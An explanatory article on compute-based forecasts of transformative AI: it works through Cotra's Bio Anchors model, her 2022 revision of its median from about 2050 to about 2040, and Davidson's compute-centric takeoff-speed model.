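# Forecasting AI timelines from compute: the successors to Bio Anchors and how their estimates are revised

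## What did Bio Anchors calculate?

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach some stated level of ability. Many rely on surveys of researchers or on judgement, but others start from computing power. Forecasters can count the arithmetic used to train an AI model, and more arithmetic has tended to produce more capable models. They can also extend past trends in the price of arithmetic and in the budgets of the companies that buy it, to estimate how much a company could afford in future years. The forecast is the date when that amount reaches the estimated amount needed to train the AI in question.

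Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), known as Bio Anchors, is a draft report of more than 200 pages written for the foundation Open Philanthropy. It tries to forecast when transformative AI (TAI) will arrive, meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Cotra pictured this as a roughly tenfold increase in the economic growth rate, from about 3% a year to about 30%.

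According to a guide to the draft by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, Cotra asked in which year an AI project might have enough computation to train a single transformative model. This is a narrower question than when TAI will arrive. Epoch AI treats the answer as a soft upper bound on the arrival date, because someone might sooner find a cleverer method than training one giant model by brute force. The bound is soft because TAI could also arrive later, if a project had the computation but lacked the data or training environments.

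The question splits in two: how much computation would the training take, and when could somebody afford that much?

A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and training compute is the total FLOP used to train a model. Because these totals are so large, forecasters count them in orders of magnitude (OOMs), where one OOM is a factor of ten and 4 OOMs is a factor of 10,000. The most compute-intensive training run of 2019, for DeepMind's StarCraft-playing program AlphaStar, took about 10^23 FLOP and cost around $1 million.

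Algorithms also improve, so a FLOP in 2030 should achieve more than a FLOP did in 2020. Effective compute corrects for this: it is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, relative to a base year. A run of 10^27 FLOP with algorithms ten times as efficient as those of 2020 counts as 10^28 FLOP in 2020 terms. The training requirement is the compute that would train the target AI with the algorithms of a stated year, and Cotra estimated it for 2020. (Her own bookkeeping lowered the requirement as algorithms improved, where the account below raises the effective compute. The crossing date is the same.)

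### Six anchors for the training requirement

Nobody had trained a transformative model, so Cotra had to estimate how much computation training one would take. She took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into producing it. Critics have disputed from the start whether biology can be used to estimate the training requirement.

Bio Anchors starts with an estimate of how fast the brain computes. Open Philanthropy had commissioned a separate report on this, whose author consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. Cotra chose a central estimate of about 10^15 FLOP per second. It is much less clear what counts as the brain's "training", so she used six possible answers, each with a probability distribution and a weight.

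| Anchor | What sets the requirement | Median, 2020 algorithms (FLOP) | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human lifetime | Brain computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upward | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-scale model, examples of seconds to minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-scale computation, as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain-scale model, examples of minutes to days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
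| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-scale model, examples of weeks to years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | not estimated | 10% |

The lifetime anchor is the simplest. Thirty-two years is about 10^9 seconds, so at 10^15 FLOP per second the total is 10^24 FLOP, only ten times the compute of the AlphaStar training run. Cotra thought this was far too low. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had been trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of text but could not do most human jobs. A comparison of human technologies with their natural counterparts also suggested that the technologies cost 3 to 5 OOMs more to manufacture. She therefore raised the median by 3 OOMs, to 10^27 FLOP.

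A second correction raised it to 10^28 FLOP. If a training run on the scale of AlphaStar's could produce a transformative model, some company would presumably have trained one already and made a fortune. So Cotra gave zero probability to requirements below 10^23 FLOP and reduced the probability of those between 10^23 and 10^27. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's distribution and about 10% of the short-horizon anchor's, and barely changed the others.

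The evolution anchor is the highest of the estimates. Cotra estimated that about 10^16 seconds had passed since the first neurons, with about 10^21 ancestors alive at any moment. Because the average ancestor was tiny, she assumed its brain was like a nematode worm's and ran at about 10^4 FLOP per second. Multiplying the three figures gives 10^41 FLOP. Cotra said she had thought about this anchor less than the others.

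In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Janvi Ahuja and Victoria Schmidt later collected the published criticisms of the evolution anchor and estimated its compute in a different way. They converted the total energy that the Earth has received from the Sun into FLOP. An earlier estimate had made the conversion at Landauer's limit, the least energy that physics allows for a computation, but living things are far less efficient than that. Ahuja and Schmidt got at most 6 × 10^40 FLOP using the efficiency of the human brain, and at most 2 × 10^40 using that of the whole human body.

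Both ceilings are below Cotra's central estimate of 10^41, so that estimate looks too high. Lowering it to 2 × 10^40 is a small correction of 0.7 OOM, in a table whose medians span 13, and it affects an anchor with a tenth of the weight. The true figure could be well below these upper bounds, since most sunlight never powered a nervous system. However, Cotra's figure leaves out the compute needed to simulate the environment in which the animals evolved, and including it would raise the estimate. Ahuja and Schmidt had meant to work on that problem but made little progress. Their review is a draft based on two months of part-time work.

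### Why the horizon multiplies everything

The three neural-network anchors carry 65% of the weight between them. Here Cotra did not count the brain's past computation at all. She supposed a model about as powerful as a brain, built like the neural networks of 2020, and asked what it would cost to train by the usual methods. Her formula was:

training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) the model performs per subjective second, the time it takes to process as much as a person would in one second (three or four words, for a reader). Cotra centred F on 10^16 FLOP, ten times the figure for the brain. P is the number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. She put it at around 3 × 10^14, a little below the number of synapses in a human brain. K × P^α is the number of training examples. She took the exponent α, about 0.8, from experiments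 on how much more data larger networks need.

The remaining term is H, the effective horizon length, which is how much subjective time the model must run before anyone can score one training example. In training, the model produces an output, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters according to its score. A model that predicts the next word is scored immediately, but one that practises running a research project might be scored only after months of subjective time, so all the computation in those months yields a single example. The number of examples stays the same, so total compute rises in proportion to H.

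Central values show the effect. In one of her worked examples Cotra set K at 1,700, and with 3 × 10^14 parameters this comes to roughly 6.5 × 10^14 examples, about two per parameter. If each takes one subjective second, training costs 6.5 × 10^30 FLOP. At an hour each the bill is about 2 × 10^34, and at a year each about 2 × 10^38. The model is the same size in all three cases. (Her published medians come from whole distributions for every term, so they do not match such products exactly.)

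Cotra's worked example was a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person. Assuming a horizon of one hour and a network between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, she estimated that training it would take 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or $200 million at 2020 prices. She was not surprised that nobody had spent that much on such a model.

She called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. The argument for long horizons starts from how slowly machines learned, with GPT-3 taking in the equivalent of 3,000 years of reading. A transformative model would have to pick up new skills about as efficiently as people do, and natural selection had worked on that ability over generations lasting months or years. Perhaps finding out which of two models learns better requires watching both for a similar length of time.

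The horizon could be shorter, however, because a human grader can reward a promising first step without waiting for the final result, and because people build long plans out of short pieces of reasoning, which a model could learn separately. OpenAI's Dota 2 program played at a high level with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts around twenty, because its skill in fast fighting made up for middling strategy. Several researchers told Cotra that learning to predict what comes next might account for most of the training compute, in which case the horizon would be very short.

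A real training run would mix horizons, and the average depends heavily on the mix. In one of Cotra's sketches, a fixed share of the data goes to skills with the shortest horizon, the same share of the remainder goes to those with the next shortest, and so on up to 32 years. The average horizon is 4.4 years if that share is 20% and 15 minutes if it is 80%.

Cotra split the range of horizon lengths into three equal bands on a logarithmic scale, with medians of 32 seconds, 8.8 hours and one year. The genome anchor is a variant of the long-horizon one. It keeps horizons of a year or more but cuts the parameter count to 7.5 × 10^8, the number of bytes in the human genome, on the reasoning that evolution searched over compact genomes and not over brains directly. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design anything so compact. She noted that if they could, the video-game learner would cost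 a little over $2 million, and somebody should already have built it.

Cotra acknowledged that the weights are judgements. She regarded the long-horizon anchor as a naive default that probably erred on the high side, and gave an 80% chance that this much compute or less would be enough. She gave the medium band the largest share because the shortcuts above seemed likely to shorten the horizon by 2 or 3 orders of magnitude, but less likely to shorten it by 5 or 6. She put the chance that even evolution's total compute would fall short at 10%, but allowed that 25% would be defensible.

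### The three trend lines

The second half of the calculation estimates how much computation a project can afford. It multiplies FLOP per dollar by the dollars spent on the largest training run and by the efficiency of the algorithms. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a study of the hardware side of the model, describes all three as logistic curves, which grow exponentially at first and later level off.

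*FLOP per dollar.* Bio Anchors started from about 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2020, which Cotra called optimistic even for a well-optimised run. It assumed that this figure would double about every 2.5 years and level off after improving by six orders of magnitude. As a check, Cotra listed possible sources of progress over the next twenty years, including better transistors, chips designed for deep learning and longer production runs. Together they multiply to a factor of about 144. Doubling every 2.5 years for twenty years gives a factor of 256, so her list implies slightly slower progress than she assumed.

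Bio Anchors assumed that algorithmic progress would halve the compute needed for a fixed level of performance every two to three years, until the total reduction reached a limit of 1 to 5 orders of magnitude, depending on the anchor. The evidence for this was thin and came mainly from one study of image classifiers.

Bio Anchors assumes that willingness to spend on the largest training run starts at $1 billion in 2025, a thousand times the cost of AlphaStar. According to Epoch AI, spending then doubles every two years until it reaches a ceiling of 1% of the GDP of the largest country. The ceiling rises by 3% a year with the economy. The precedents were the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, which took around 0.5% of American GDP for about four years, and Cotra expected AI to be worth more than either.

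### One case by hand

As an example, we use the median of the medium-horizon anchor, 3 × 10^34 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. To simplify the arithmetic, we assume that algorithmic efficiency doubles every three years and that US GDP in 2020 was $21 trillion, and we ignore the gradual flattening of the curves.

In Bio Anchors, the price of computation halves six times between 2020 and 2035, so a dollar buys 64 times as much. Spending doubles five times between 2025 and 2035, to $32 billion, and reaches its ceiling in about 2042. By 2050 the price has halved twelve times since 2020.

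| | 2035 | 2050 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FLOP per dollar | 6.4 × 10^18 | 4.1 × 10^20 |
| Largest budget | $32 billion | $510 billion |
| Physical compute (FLOP) | 2 × 10^29 | 2.1 × 10^32 |
| Gain from algorithms since 2020 | 32 times | 1,024 times |
| Effective compute (2020 FLOP) | 6.6 × 10^30 | 2.1 × 10^35 |

The richest project can buy about 1/4,500 of the required compute in 2035 and seven times the requirement in 2050. It can buy 2.5 × 10^34 FLOP in 2046 and 4.3 × 10^34 in 2047, and the requirement falls between those two amounts. If this requirement were correct, a transformative model would become affordable in late 2046.

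The assumptions about ceilings matter here. Stop algorithmic progress at 2 OOMs, well within Cotra's range, and the crossing slips to about 2051.

The horizon length matters more. With the original settings, the short-horizon median of 10^31 FLOP becomes affordable in 2035 or 2036. The long-horizon median of 10^38 FLOP becomes affordable in about 2062, and only if algorithms keep improving past 4 orders of magnitude. The evolution median is near the limit of what the trend lines reach by 2100.

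### From many cases to a median near 2050

Cotra did this for the entire distribution of requirements. For any given year, the trend lines give the effective compute that the best-funded project can afford. Cotra took the fraction of each anchor's distribution that lies below that amount, multiplied it by the anchor's weight, and added up the results. The sum is the probability that enough compute is affordable by that year.

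On the simplified numbers above, the medium-horizon anchor contributes 15 percentage points to the probability of TAI by late 2046, half of its 30% weight. The lifetime, short-horizon and genome anchors have passed their medians by then and contribute more than half of their combined 35%. The long-horizon and evolution anchors contribute less than half of theirs. The remaining 10%, for "none of these", never contributes anything, because Cotra assumed that a requirement above the evolution anchor would rule out TAI for the rest of the century. The total reaches 50% a few years later.

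With the full curves, the probability was about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, according to Epoch AI, and it passed one half in 2052. Cotra rounded that year to 2050 to avoid implying more precision than she had. In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) described her 2020 result as a median of about 2050, with roughly a 15% chance by 2036, and said this was close to her overall view at the time. When she first circulated the work, in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that the numbers were "very much in flux" and that most of her effort had gone into the structure.

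The spread of dates comes mainly from uncertainty about the compute requirement. Cotra published conservative and aggressive versions alongside her best guess, but each version used a single curve for each trend rather than a range of possible curves. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, later argued that using single values for the halving times of prices and algorithms made the model overconfident, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*

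The curves were also fixed in advance as functions of the calendar year, so nothing that happened in AI could change them. If AI systems could do half the work of designing chips and improving algorithms by 2040, Bio Anchors would still forecast the same compute prices and algorithmic efficiency for 2041 as it would without their help. The ceiling on spending would stay at 1% of GDP even if those systems earned their owners a fortune.

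## Why did its author move her forecast ten years earlier?

In August 2022, about two years after finishing Bio Anchors, Cotra published new probabilities for TAI. Her median moved from about 2050 to about 2040. She called the new numbers rough and expected them to be volatile.

| Probability of TAI | Reached by (2020 view) | Reached by (2022 view) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | about 2032 | about 2026 |
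| 15% | 2036 | 2030 |
| 50% | about 2050 | about 2040 |
| 60% | about 2064 | 2050 |

Cotra raised her probability of TAI by 2036 from 15% to 35%, which roughly triples the odds. She took this to mean that what she had seen and worked out since 2020 was three times as likely in a world where TAI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't.

The new numbers fit together awkwardly. The probability of TAI rises by almost 4 percentage points a year between 2036 and 2040, but by only 1 point a year in the 2040s. If TAI had not arrived by 2040, the forecast would then give it just a 20% chance of arriving by 2050. Slower growth in spending could explain some of the drop, since companies cannot keep multiplying their budgets once a training run costs tens of billions of dollars. But nobody in 2022 could know that the slowdown would come so close to 2040. Allowing for that uncertainty would smooth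 the curve, so the figures are best read as separate rounded judgements.

Cotra gave seven reasons for moving to earlier dates, roughly in order of importance.

| Reason | Kind of change | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automating AI research is enough | Definition | Further thought |
| Efficient learning of new skills may be unnecessary | Structure, following from the definition | Further thought |
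| A separate "GPT-N" anchor | Structure | Further thought |
| Spending and research respond to AI's success | Structure | Further thought |
| Deep learning did not hit a wall | New observation | Evidence since 2020 |
| Some benchmarks fell surprisingly fast | New observation | Evidence since 2020 |
| FLOP per dollar was too low | Corrected data | Mostly facts about 2020 |

Her top four reasons for the change all came from thinking further about the problem, so most of the ten-year move was not a response to new AI results.

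### A lower bar for transformative AI

In 2020 Cotra had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought that automating most of the work of machine-learning research and engineering would be enough. AI that could do this would make AI development many times faster, and the resulting better AI could then automate science. In her simplified example, human researchers need ten more years to build an AI scientist. If they suddenly had AI developers that made progress ten times as fast, they would need only one year.

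Cotra's date moved partly because she changed what she was forecasting. Automating AI research is easier than automating every field, so switching to that target would give an earlier date even if she had learned nothing new about AI. Comparing 2040 with 2050 therefore overstates how much her view of the technology changed. The size of the overstatement depends on the delay between automated AI research and the old target. In Cotra's example the delay is only a year, so the date for the old target also moves almost ten years earlier.

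However, a tenfold speed-up is possible only if human labour is the main limit on AI research. Readers of her post objected that computing power is also a limit, because researchers often need large experiments to test an idea. If the AI developers had to share chips, the delay could be much longer than a year.

The lower bar also changed her view of the effective horizon length. She had expected long horizons mainly because she thought a transformative model would need to learn new skills efficiently, and this had raised her median to several subjective hours.

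She now thought the first transformative models could probably do without this ability. A model that writes code can learn from public code, companies' internal code and recordings of engineers' keystrokes. Most of the reasoning behind a program is also visible in the program, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking behind the experiment. Such a model could learn slowly from a vast number of examples and then do work similar to what it had seen in training. It could still speed up AI research, for instance by searching through many small changes to network designs and training algorithms.

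Cotra had not concluded that the compute needed to learn from little data was falling. Some people had cited EfficientZero, a program that learned how a video game works from about two hours of play, as evidence that it was. She replied that a person works out what is going on within about a minute. She would have been more impressed by a model that trained on several games and could then play an unfamiliar one decently after a few hours' experience.

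In Bio Anchors, moving entirely from the medium-horizon anchor to the short-horizon one would bring the date forward by about eleven years on the simplified trend lines, but Cotra moved only part of the way.

### Changes to the structure of the model

Under the GPT-N anchor, training a transformative model would take about as much compute as scaling up a language model like GPT-3 to roughly the size of a brain. A language model's horizon is about one second, which is at the short end of the range for the original short-horizon anchor. That range ran from about one second to about 1,000 seconds and was centred on 32.

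Going from 32 seconds to one cuts the compute requirement by a factor of 32, or 1.5 orders of magnitude. At the simplified trend lines' growth rate for effective compute in the 2030s, the requirement is met about four years earlier.

The anchor still applies if developers train a model to predict text and then train it by trial and error on other tasks, as long as the later training needs several orders of magnitude less data than the original run. Cotra had thought of this possibility in 2020, but only gave it its own place in the model once the lower bar had made short horizons look more likely.

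Her next change concerned the trend lines, which she had fixed in advance in 2020 and now wanted to relate to the amount invested in research. If early AI products made money, investors would put more into chips and algorithms, and both would improve faster than the old trends implied. AI systems might also do some of the research themselves, adding more effort than any realistic amount of hiring could. Cotra, who credited the point to the researcher Carl Shulman, used it to argue for faster progress but did not give a revised growth rate. Tom Davidson later built a full model of how this would happen.

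### What two years of AI results added

Bio Anchors had already assumed an 80% chance that scaling up 2020 methods with a large but not astronomical amount of compute would eventually produce a transformative model. Deep learning did not stall between 2020 and 2022, which made Cotra modestly more confident in that assumption.

She was less sure how far the benchmark results should move her forecast. AI systems had improved faster than forecasters predicted on some standard tests, most notably MATH (competition mathematics problems) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects). She thought this was a reason to expect earlier dates, and allowed that she might be giving it too little weight.

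Bio Anchors made very few predictions about what AI should be able to do in 2022. It compared models with animal brains by the amount of computation they perform, and Cotra asked how well a mouse would write code if people had bred mice for coding over thousands of years. Nobody can answer that, so a good result on a coding test was little evidence for or against Bio Anchors. The main exception was her expectation that training models to learn efficiently would still take a lot of computation, which had held up. A forecaster with so few near-term predictions to check will tend to revise by rethinking the assumptions, as Cotra did.

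### The hardware correction

Cotra now thought that her starting point of 10^17 FLOP per dollar was almost ten times too low, for three reasons, which Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, sets out:

- Cotra had used Nvidia's V100 chip, released in 2018, as her reference. The A100, released in 2020, was two to three times as powerful per dollar.
- She had used the ordinary rental price of about $1 an hour, but big companies pay two to three times less.
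- She had assumed that training runs use a third of a chip's maximum speed. Developers had since raised this to about half.

Taking the middle of each range gives 2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5, or about 9.4. This is about 3.2 doublings, and Cotra's trend had FLOP per dollar doubling every 2.5 years, so the correction equals 3.2 × 2.5 = 8 years of hardware progress. A dollar at the corrected starting point bought about as much computation as the original trend projected for 2028.

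Multiplying FLOP per dollar by 9.4 moves the forecast by less than eight years, because spending and algorithms are improving at the same time and would have supplied part of that factor anyway. For the medium-horizon median, it moves the crossing four years earlier, from late 2046 to late 2042, even though this change is at the bottom of her list.

Little of this was new information about the pace of AI. The discount for big companies already existed in 2020, and the original report mentions the A100. Only the better use of each chip clearly came after the report.

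Cotra corrected the starting point and kept the 2.5-year doubling time, which measurements support. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* gives a doubling time of 2.3 years for 91 chips running at the 16-bit precision common in AI training, and 2.95 years for the top chips.

She made no similar correction to algorithmic progress, although she wrote in her 2020 report that she had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. Her estimate drew on a study of image classifiers, which found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance had halved about every 16 months. She had lengthened this to two to three years because, she reasoned, researchers can work directly on a narrow test with a clear score but not on a transformative model that does not exist yet. Such a model might also need separate advances in several areas, such as vision and language.

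That is a reasonable argument for some adjustment, but the size was a guess, and it matters more than the hardware correction. If we put the unadjusted 16 months into the medium-horizon case and keep everything else at its 2020 value, the crossing comes about eight years earlier. (Algorithms would have to improve by a little over 4 OOMs, near the top of the range that Cotra allowed.) In 2022 she expected greater investment to speed up algorithmic research, but she did not change the underlying trend. Astral Codex Ten later called this the model's worst error, putting actual algorithmic progress at 200% a year and the model's assumption at 30%.

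### Reasons for later dates

Cotra also had reasons to move her forecast later, though she considered them much weaker overall. Scaling laws published in 2022 implied that a brain-sized model would need more training data than she had assumed.

She was also surprised that companies had not made more commercial use of language models. She had expected assistants that write emails and do simple shopping, and coding tools that excited people more than OpenAI's Codex did. Perhaps the models were less impressive than she had thought, or perhaps turning a capable model into a useful product was harder. Some readers suggested that large companies were afraid of bad publicity if a model misbehaved. OpenAI released ChatGPT three months later, and the lack of popular products soon no longer counted as evidence.

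The last reason was a fall in technology shares, which made a billion-dollar training run by 2025 seem a little less likely to her. Superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) expected far less spending. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, their median estimate for the cost of the largest training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million. According to Hadshar, developers had already spent more than that by 2023, but the most expensive run still cost less than a tenth of Cotra's $1 billion.

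The superforecasters also expected spending to double every 8.4 years after 2024 and the price of computation to halve every 4.1 years. Putting their inputs into Cotra's model gives a median of about 2090, and spending growth accounts for more of the difference than any other input. So a forecaster could accept her estimate of the training requirement and still end up 50 years away from her new date. (The superforecasters did not accept the model itself. In a survey afterwards, they gave TAI a chance of under 4% by 2070.)

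Cotra also rejected some claims that people with short timelines often make. She did not expect researchers to stumble on a "deep core of intelligence" that would suddenly make AI far more general. She saw only about a 15% chance that somebody would train TAI for less than $10 billion.

### Incentives to revise too little or too much

Cotra was unusually frank about the social pressures on her forecast, including one against large revisions. The further she moved from her 2020 view, the more people would doubt that it had been reasonable, while staying close to it kept some chance of being proved right.

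Other pressures pushed her towards earlier dates. Most of her friends and colleagues already felt TAI was coming soon, and for many of them this helped to justify a career spent on AI risk. The new forecast also made her own career choices look better. People constantly told her that her timelines were too long and almost never that they were too short, although most economists and machine-learning researchers would probably have thought them too short. She admitted that she was less curious about their objections than she should have been. She also spent most of her time imagining worlds in which AI moves fast, partly because slow ones are harder to picture and less gripping.

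Cotra did not know how to correct for any of this. The pressures work in opposite directions but do not necessarily cancel out, and they do not affect all of her reasons equally. It is much harder to check whether automating AI research would be enough, or whether short training horizons would do, than to check what an A100 costs. She had arrived at both views partly through discussions with other people who worked on AI risk.

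## How does Davidson's model let AI speed up its own development?

Cotra had left open how much AI's earnings and its help with research would speed up progress in chips and algorithms. Davidson (2023) tried to calculate this in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. He wrote the report for Open Philanthropy and, like Cotra, credited Carl Shulman with many of the core ideas. Epoch AI programmed the model and ran the simulations. Readers can run the model with their own inputs on a website, which Epoch AI describes in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*.

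The Full Takeoff Model keeps the training requirement from Bio Anchors but makes two large changes. Progress in chips and algorithms depends on the amount of research done rather than on the calendar year. AI also takes over part of that research long before it can do all of it.

Davidson's target is AGI, meaning AI that could readily perform about 100% of cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. It could be one system or many working together. "Readily" means that using the AI for a task would be profitable, and that organisations could adapt their work to it within a year if they made this a priority. He weights each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020.

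Davidson defines takeoff as the period between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate 100%. To automate a task, AI must be able to perform it, and there must be enough chips to run the copies that would replace everyone now doing it. World GDP is about $100 trillion and about half of it pays for labour, so automating a fifth of that work would be worth roughly $10 trillion a year. Davidson called the 20% starting point fairly arbitrary, but AI might reach 5% through just one or two successes such as driving, and by 50% it might already be transforming the economy.

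### Distance and speed

The calculation starts from an identity:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

All three terms refer to the largest training run of the day, and "software" is the efficiency of its algorithms relative to 2020. Because the terms multiply, their growth rates add:

g(effective compute) = g(software) + g(FLOP per dollar) + g(dollars spent)

Here g is a continuous growth rate, so a quantity growing at rate g for t years increases by a factor of e^(gt). At 69% a year it doubles each year, and at 230% it grows tenfold, or one OOM. In an example from Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report*, spending grows at 30% a year and the other two terms at 40% each. The total is 110%, or about half an OOM a year, so 6 OOMs take about 13 years.

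The length of takeoff is therefore roughly the size of the effective FLOP gap divided by the speed at which effective compute grows. Davidson defines the gap as how many times more effective compute it takes to train AGI than to train AI that can perform 20% of cognitive tasks. His best guess was 4 orders of magnitude, a factor of 10,000, but he thought anything from about 1 to 8 orders of magnitude was plausible.

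In Davidson's central scenario, training AGI with 2020 algorithms takes 10^36 FLOP, and training AI that can perform 20% of tasks takes 10^32. The AGI figure is the Bio Anchors median for transformative AI, about 10^35, multiplied by ten because AGI should be harder to build. The model interpolates between the two figures to find how much compute AI needs to perform other shares of tasks, such as 30% or 70%.

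Nobody had trained either system, so the evidence for the gap is indirect. The largest known training run in July 2022 used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, almost 12 OOMs below 10^36. Davidson doubted that 10^27 FLOP would be enough to train AI capable of a fifth of all cognitive work, which leaves at most 9 OOMs between the two systems.

Davidson got a gap of about 5 OOMs from comparing language models. GPT-3 used around 300 times as much effective compute as GPT-2. After trying both, he guessed that getting from a fifth of cognitive tasks to all of them would take about two more improvements of that size. He also used an extrapolation of benchmark scores by the researcher Lukas Finnveden, in which larger versions of GPT master the easiest tests 4 or 5 OOMs before the hardest. The gap for the whole economy could be wider, because jobs vary much more than language benchmarks do.

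Evidence from human brains suggests a much smaller gap. In studies of brain volume, a 10% larger brain is associated with about 4.5 more IQ points. If that relation held far beyond the data, a brain ten times larger would have about 110 more points, roughly the difference between an IQ of 45 and one of 155. A model ten times larger also needs about ten times as much data, so its training takes 100 times the compute, a gap of 2 OOMs.

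This argument has a serious weakness because it treats ability as a single scale. A calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which a person with an IQ of 45 cannot do in their head. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an account of the model on the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes the same objection, noting that AI could already write coherent, well-spelled essays, which many people cannot. AI with such uneven strengths might take over 20% of cognitive work while still being very far from able to do the rest.

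Differences in effective horizon length, a concept from Bio Anchors, could also widen the gap. If AI can learn the first 20% of tasks from examples lasting seconds but needs examples lasting months for the rest, the gap is more than 5 orders of magnitude. However, automating part of a job is awkward because someone has to rearrange the work around the AI. Companies might get little use out of AI until it can do nearly the whole job, which would narrow the gap.

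Davidson weighted these considerations by how informative he found them, and the weighted average helped him settle on a gap of 4 OOMs. He also varied the gap with the training requirement, using 2 to 3 OOMs if AGI takes 10^30 FLOP and 5 to 6 if it takes 10^38 or more. None of the evidence measures the gap directly. He ranked the gap second, after the training requirement, among the inputs that matter most and are least certain.

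### How research turns into progress

The speed depends on how much progress each extra dollar of research buys. Davidson took his answer from semi-endogenous growth theory, a branch of economics in which research drives technological progress but new ideas become harder to find. For software, it comes down to two equations:

R = the sum of I^λ over all years so far

S = k × R^r

- S is the efficiency of software.
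- I is the research input in one year, in inflation-adjusted dollars or researcher-years.
- λ is a number between 0 and 1 that allows for duplicated effort. If it is below 1, ten researchers working at the same time achieve less than ten times as much as one.
- R is the cumulative research input after that allowance.
- k is a constant that sets the units.
- r is the returns to research, the number of times S doubles when R doubles once.

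Software's growth rate is r times that of cumulative research, or g(S) = r × g(R). If cumulative research grows by 10% a year and r is 2, software improves by 20% a year. The same equations apply to hardware, with FLOP per dollar in place of S. Economists usually write the theory with a parameter φ for how quickly ideas run out, where r = 1/(1 − φ).

Each doubling of S takes 2^(1/r) times as much effective research as the one before. Davidson's values for r are 1.25 for software and 5.2 for hardware, so each doubling takes 74% more research than the last for software and 14% more for hardware. Progress therefore continues but slows down unless research input keeps growing.

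The hardware value is based on decades of data. Between 2006 and 2022, cumulative spending on semiconductor research grew by 5.4% a year, while the FLOP per dollar of graphics chips grew by 28% a year. Dividing the second rate by the first gives 5.2. The same calculation for all chips gives 7.1 for 1970 to 2008 and 4.3 for 2008 to 2018. Davidson assumed that returns would fall further as chips approach physical limits.

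The evidence for software is much weaker. Davidson compared the 16-month halving time for image classifiers, a growth rate of 52% a year, with an estimate that research input in computer vision was growing by 20% a year. That gives returns of about 2.5. He then halved the figure to 1.25 to match Cotra's allowance, so her assumption of slow algorithmic progress carries over into the Full Takeoff Model. He estimated that using returns of 2.5 instead would bring AGI about three years closer.

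To forecast research spending, Davidson assumed that governments, investors and companies would "wake up" to the value of AI when it could readily automate about 6% of cognitive tasks. Before then, in his model, spending on hardware research grows by about 4% a year and spending on software research by about 20%. Afterwards, the rates are 17% and 25%.

Davidson described these figures as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". For hardware research, he looked at American defence research, which grew by 15% a year between 1950 and 1962, and Nvidia's research budget, which grew by 19% a year between 2016 and 2021. He expected global spending on AI chips to grow by about 22% a year, partly because munitions output grew by 20% to 45% a year during the Second World War in most of the countries he looked at. He chose a figure near the bottom of that range because chips are much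 harder to make than munitions.

Higher spending on hardware research takes time to have an effect because decades of earlier research already count towards the cumulative total. If annual spending starts growing by 17% a year, the total takes about eight years to start growing by more than 10% a year. FLOP per dollar would eventually grow by 17% × 5.2, or 88% a year, but at first it would still double only about every three years.

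There is also a quicker way to make the largest run bigger, which is to give it a larger share of the chips that already exist. Davidson estimated that in 2022 this share could rise by 3 or 4 OOMs before one run was using about 10% of the world's computing power, but that only 1 or 2 OOMs would be left by 2030. (His documents are inconsistent about how fast the share would rise. They mention a tripling each year but also a growth rate of 72% to 75%, which is only about a doubling. His totals fit the slower rate.)

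Just after wake-up, software contributes 31% to annual growth, FLOP per dollar 23%, worldwide spending on chips 22%, and the rising share of chips 75%. These add up to about 150% a year, or roughly 0.7 OOM by Davidson's rounding. Once the share stops rising, growth slows to around 0.4 OOM a year.

If the gap is 4 OOMs, the rising share covers one and the other terms cover the remaining three in about eight years, so the average speed is 0.5 OOM a year. At the speed in Bio Anchors, which Davidson put at 0.36 OOM a year and later at 0.26, the same gap would take 11 to 15 years.

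### What partial automation is worth

So far people have done all the research. To add AI, Davidson used a standard tool from the economics of automation, the CES production function. CES stands for "constant elasticity of substitution", which describes how easily more work on one task can make up for less on another. With only two kinds of worker, people and AI, the function is:

Y = [x × a^ρ + (1 − x) × h^ρ]^(1/ρ)

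Y is total output, as a multiple of what people would produce without the AI, and x is the share of tasks that AI has automated. Output per task is a for the automated tasks and h for the tasks people still do, both as multiples of the output per task before automation. The parameter ρ sets how well the tasks substitute for each other. At Davidson's best guess of −0.5, they complement each other, so the tasks left to people limit total output.

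Suppose AI automates half of all tasks. The people who did them move to the other half, where there are now twice as many workers per task, so h is 2. If AI does as much per task as they do, a is also 2 and total output doubles. If there are enough AI workers to do ten times as much per task as people do, output rises to 4.6 times its original level. Even with unlimited AI workers, output cannot exceed eight times its original level.

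Automating a share x of tasks raises output by at least 1/(1 − x) and at most 1/(1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ). When ρ is −0.5, the upper limit is 1/(1 − x)^3.

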